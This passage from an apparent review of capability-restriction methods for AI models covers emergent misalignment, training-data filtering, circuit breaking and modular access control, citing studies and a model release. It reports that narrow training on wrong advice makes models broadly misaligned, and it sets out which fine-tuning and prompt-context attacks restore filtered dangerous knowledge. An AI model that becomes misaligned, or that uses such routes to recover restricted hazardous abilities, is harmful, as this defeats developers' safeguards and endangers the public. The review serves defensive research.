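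One explanation is that the training changes which character the model plays. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found an internal feature, associated with morally questionable characters, that was more active in the misaligned models. Increasing its activity made a normal model misbehave, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues seem to rely on the same tendency when they use stories to show the model a good character, hoping it will behave like that character elsewhere.

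Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) offer a complementary explanation in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They could train a model to give bad advice only on medicine, but they had to penalise changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training led to general misalignment, which fitted the data with a smaller change to the model than narrow misalignment did.

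These results suggest a risk in applying NTL to language models. A wrong digit from a restricted image classifier has no moral significance, but Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that training a language model on incorrect advice, including health advice, also made it broadly misaligned. A developer who blocked dangerous biology by teaching the model wrong answers might therefore make it behave worse on other subjects.

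### Leaving material out of training

A developer can also restrict an ability by leaving the relevant text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had another model list key terms from 24,453 documents on such topics. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training text. The weaker filter used a small classifier to restore harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

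On the usual multiple-choice test of the models' knowledge, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored at about the level of guessing, and they showed no visible loss on unrelated subjects.

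They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which suppresses an ability a model already has. Circuit breaking trains small added components to redirect the model's internal activity on harmful text while preserving it on harmless text.

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Partly effective | More effective |
| Each answer rated separately | More effective | Partly effective |
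| Fine-tuning on dangerous biology | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Fails far sooner |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | No change | Fails quickly |
| Prompt includes a passage with the answer | Fails | Effective |
| Fine-tuning and a passage with the answer | Fails | Fails |

The Wikipedia result shows the difference most clearly. Those articles were not chosen to teach dangerous biology, so the model must still have had that knowledge despite the block. Similarly, further training without any target labels restored much of the target accuracy of restricted image classifiers. A filtered model has much less knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to supply what is missing.

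An attacker can still teach the model the filtered material. Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps used about 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the original training text, and took around 17 hours on two processors. Earlier defences typically failed within a few hundred steps, but this is still evidence of only weak resistance. Filtering can also at most leave a model ignorant, whereas SOPHON made an image classifier a worse starting point for training than random weights.

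These experiments also do not show whether the filter generalises. The key terms came from the same collection of documents that O'Brien and colleagues later used for the fine-tuning attack. Documents on a dangerous topic with a different vocabulary could have passed through the filter, and the model might already have learned the topic from them.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data. It brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model was more useful, because it made the model resist using dangerous information in a prompt. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning when the prompt also included a passage containing the answer.

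In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Anthropic describes an intermediate approach that places dual-use knowledge in separate modules that can be switched on or off. A company could then give only trusted users access to that knowledge. If it released the model's weights publicly, it would presumably have to leave these modules out, since anyone could switch them on.

### Why filtering did less to Kimi's hacking ability

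Filtering the training data had a much smaller effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. Filtering prevented only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3.

This still served Moonshot's limited aim of not extending what freely available models can do. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which the unfiltered version would have surpassed but the released version did not.

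The stage at which material was removed probably explains part of the difference from *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it inherited what K3 had learned. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed security material from mid-training and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, but kept the general coding tasks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of pretraining.

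The kind of ability probably also matters. A model can't easily work out from other subjects which mutations appeared in a particular virus experiment. Exploiting a software flaw depends much more on understanding code, which Moonshot wanted the model to do well. The test also gave Kimi the program's source code and a hint, much as O'Brien and colleagues put the answer in the prompt in some of their tests. Kimi still had to work out the attack, however. Filtering out facts is therefore more promising than filtering out examples of a skill that the model can still learn from permitted examples.

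O'Brien and colleagues note that a model that only looks up dangerous information may add little, because a person could use the same search tool directly. This is less reassuring for a model that can find a flaw and write the attack itself. If filtering leaves most of that ability intact, the developer still depends on the model to refuse in settings that its safety training did not cover.
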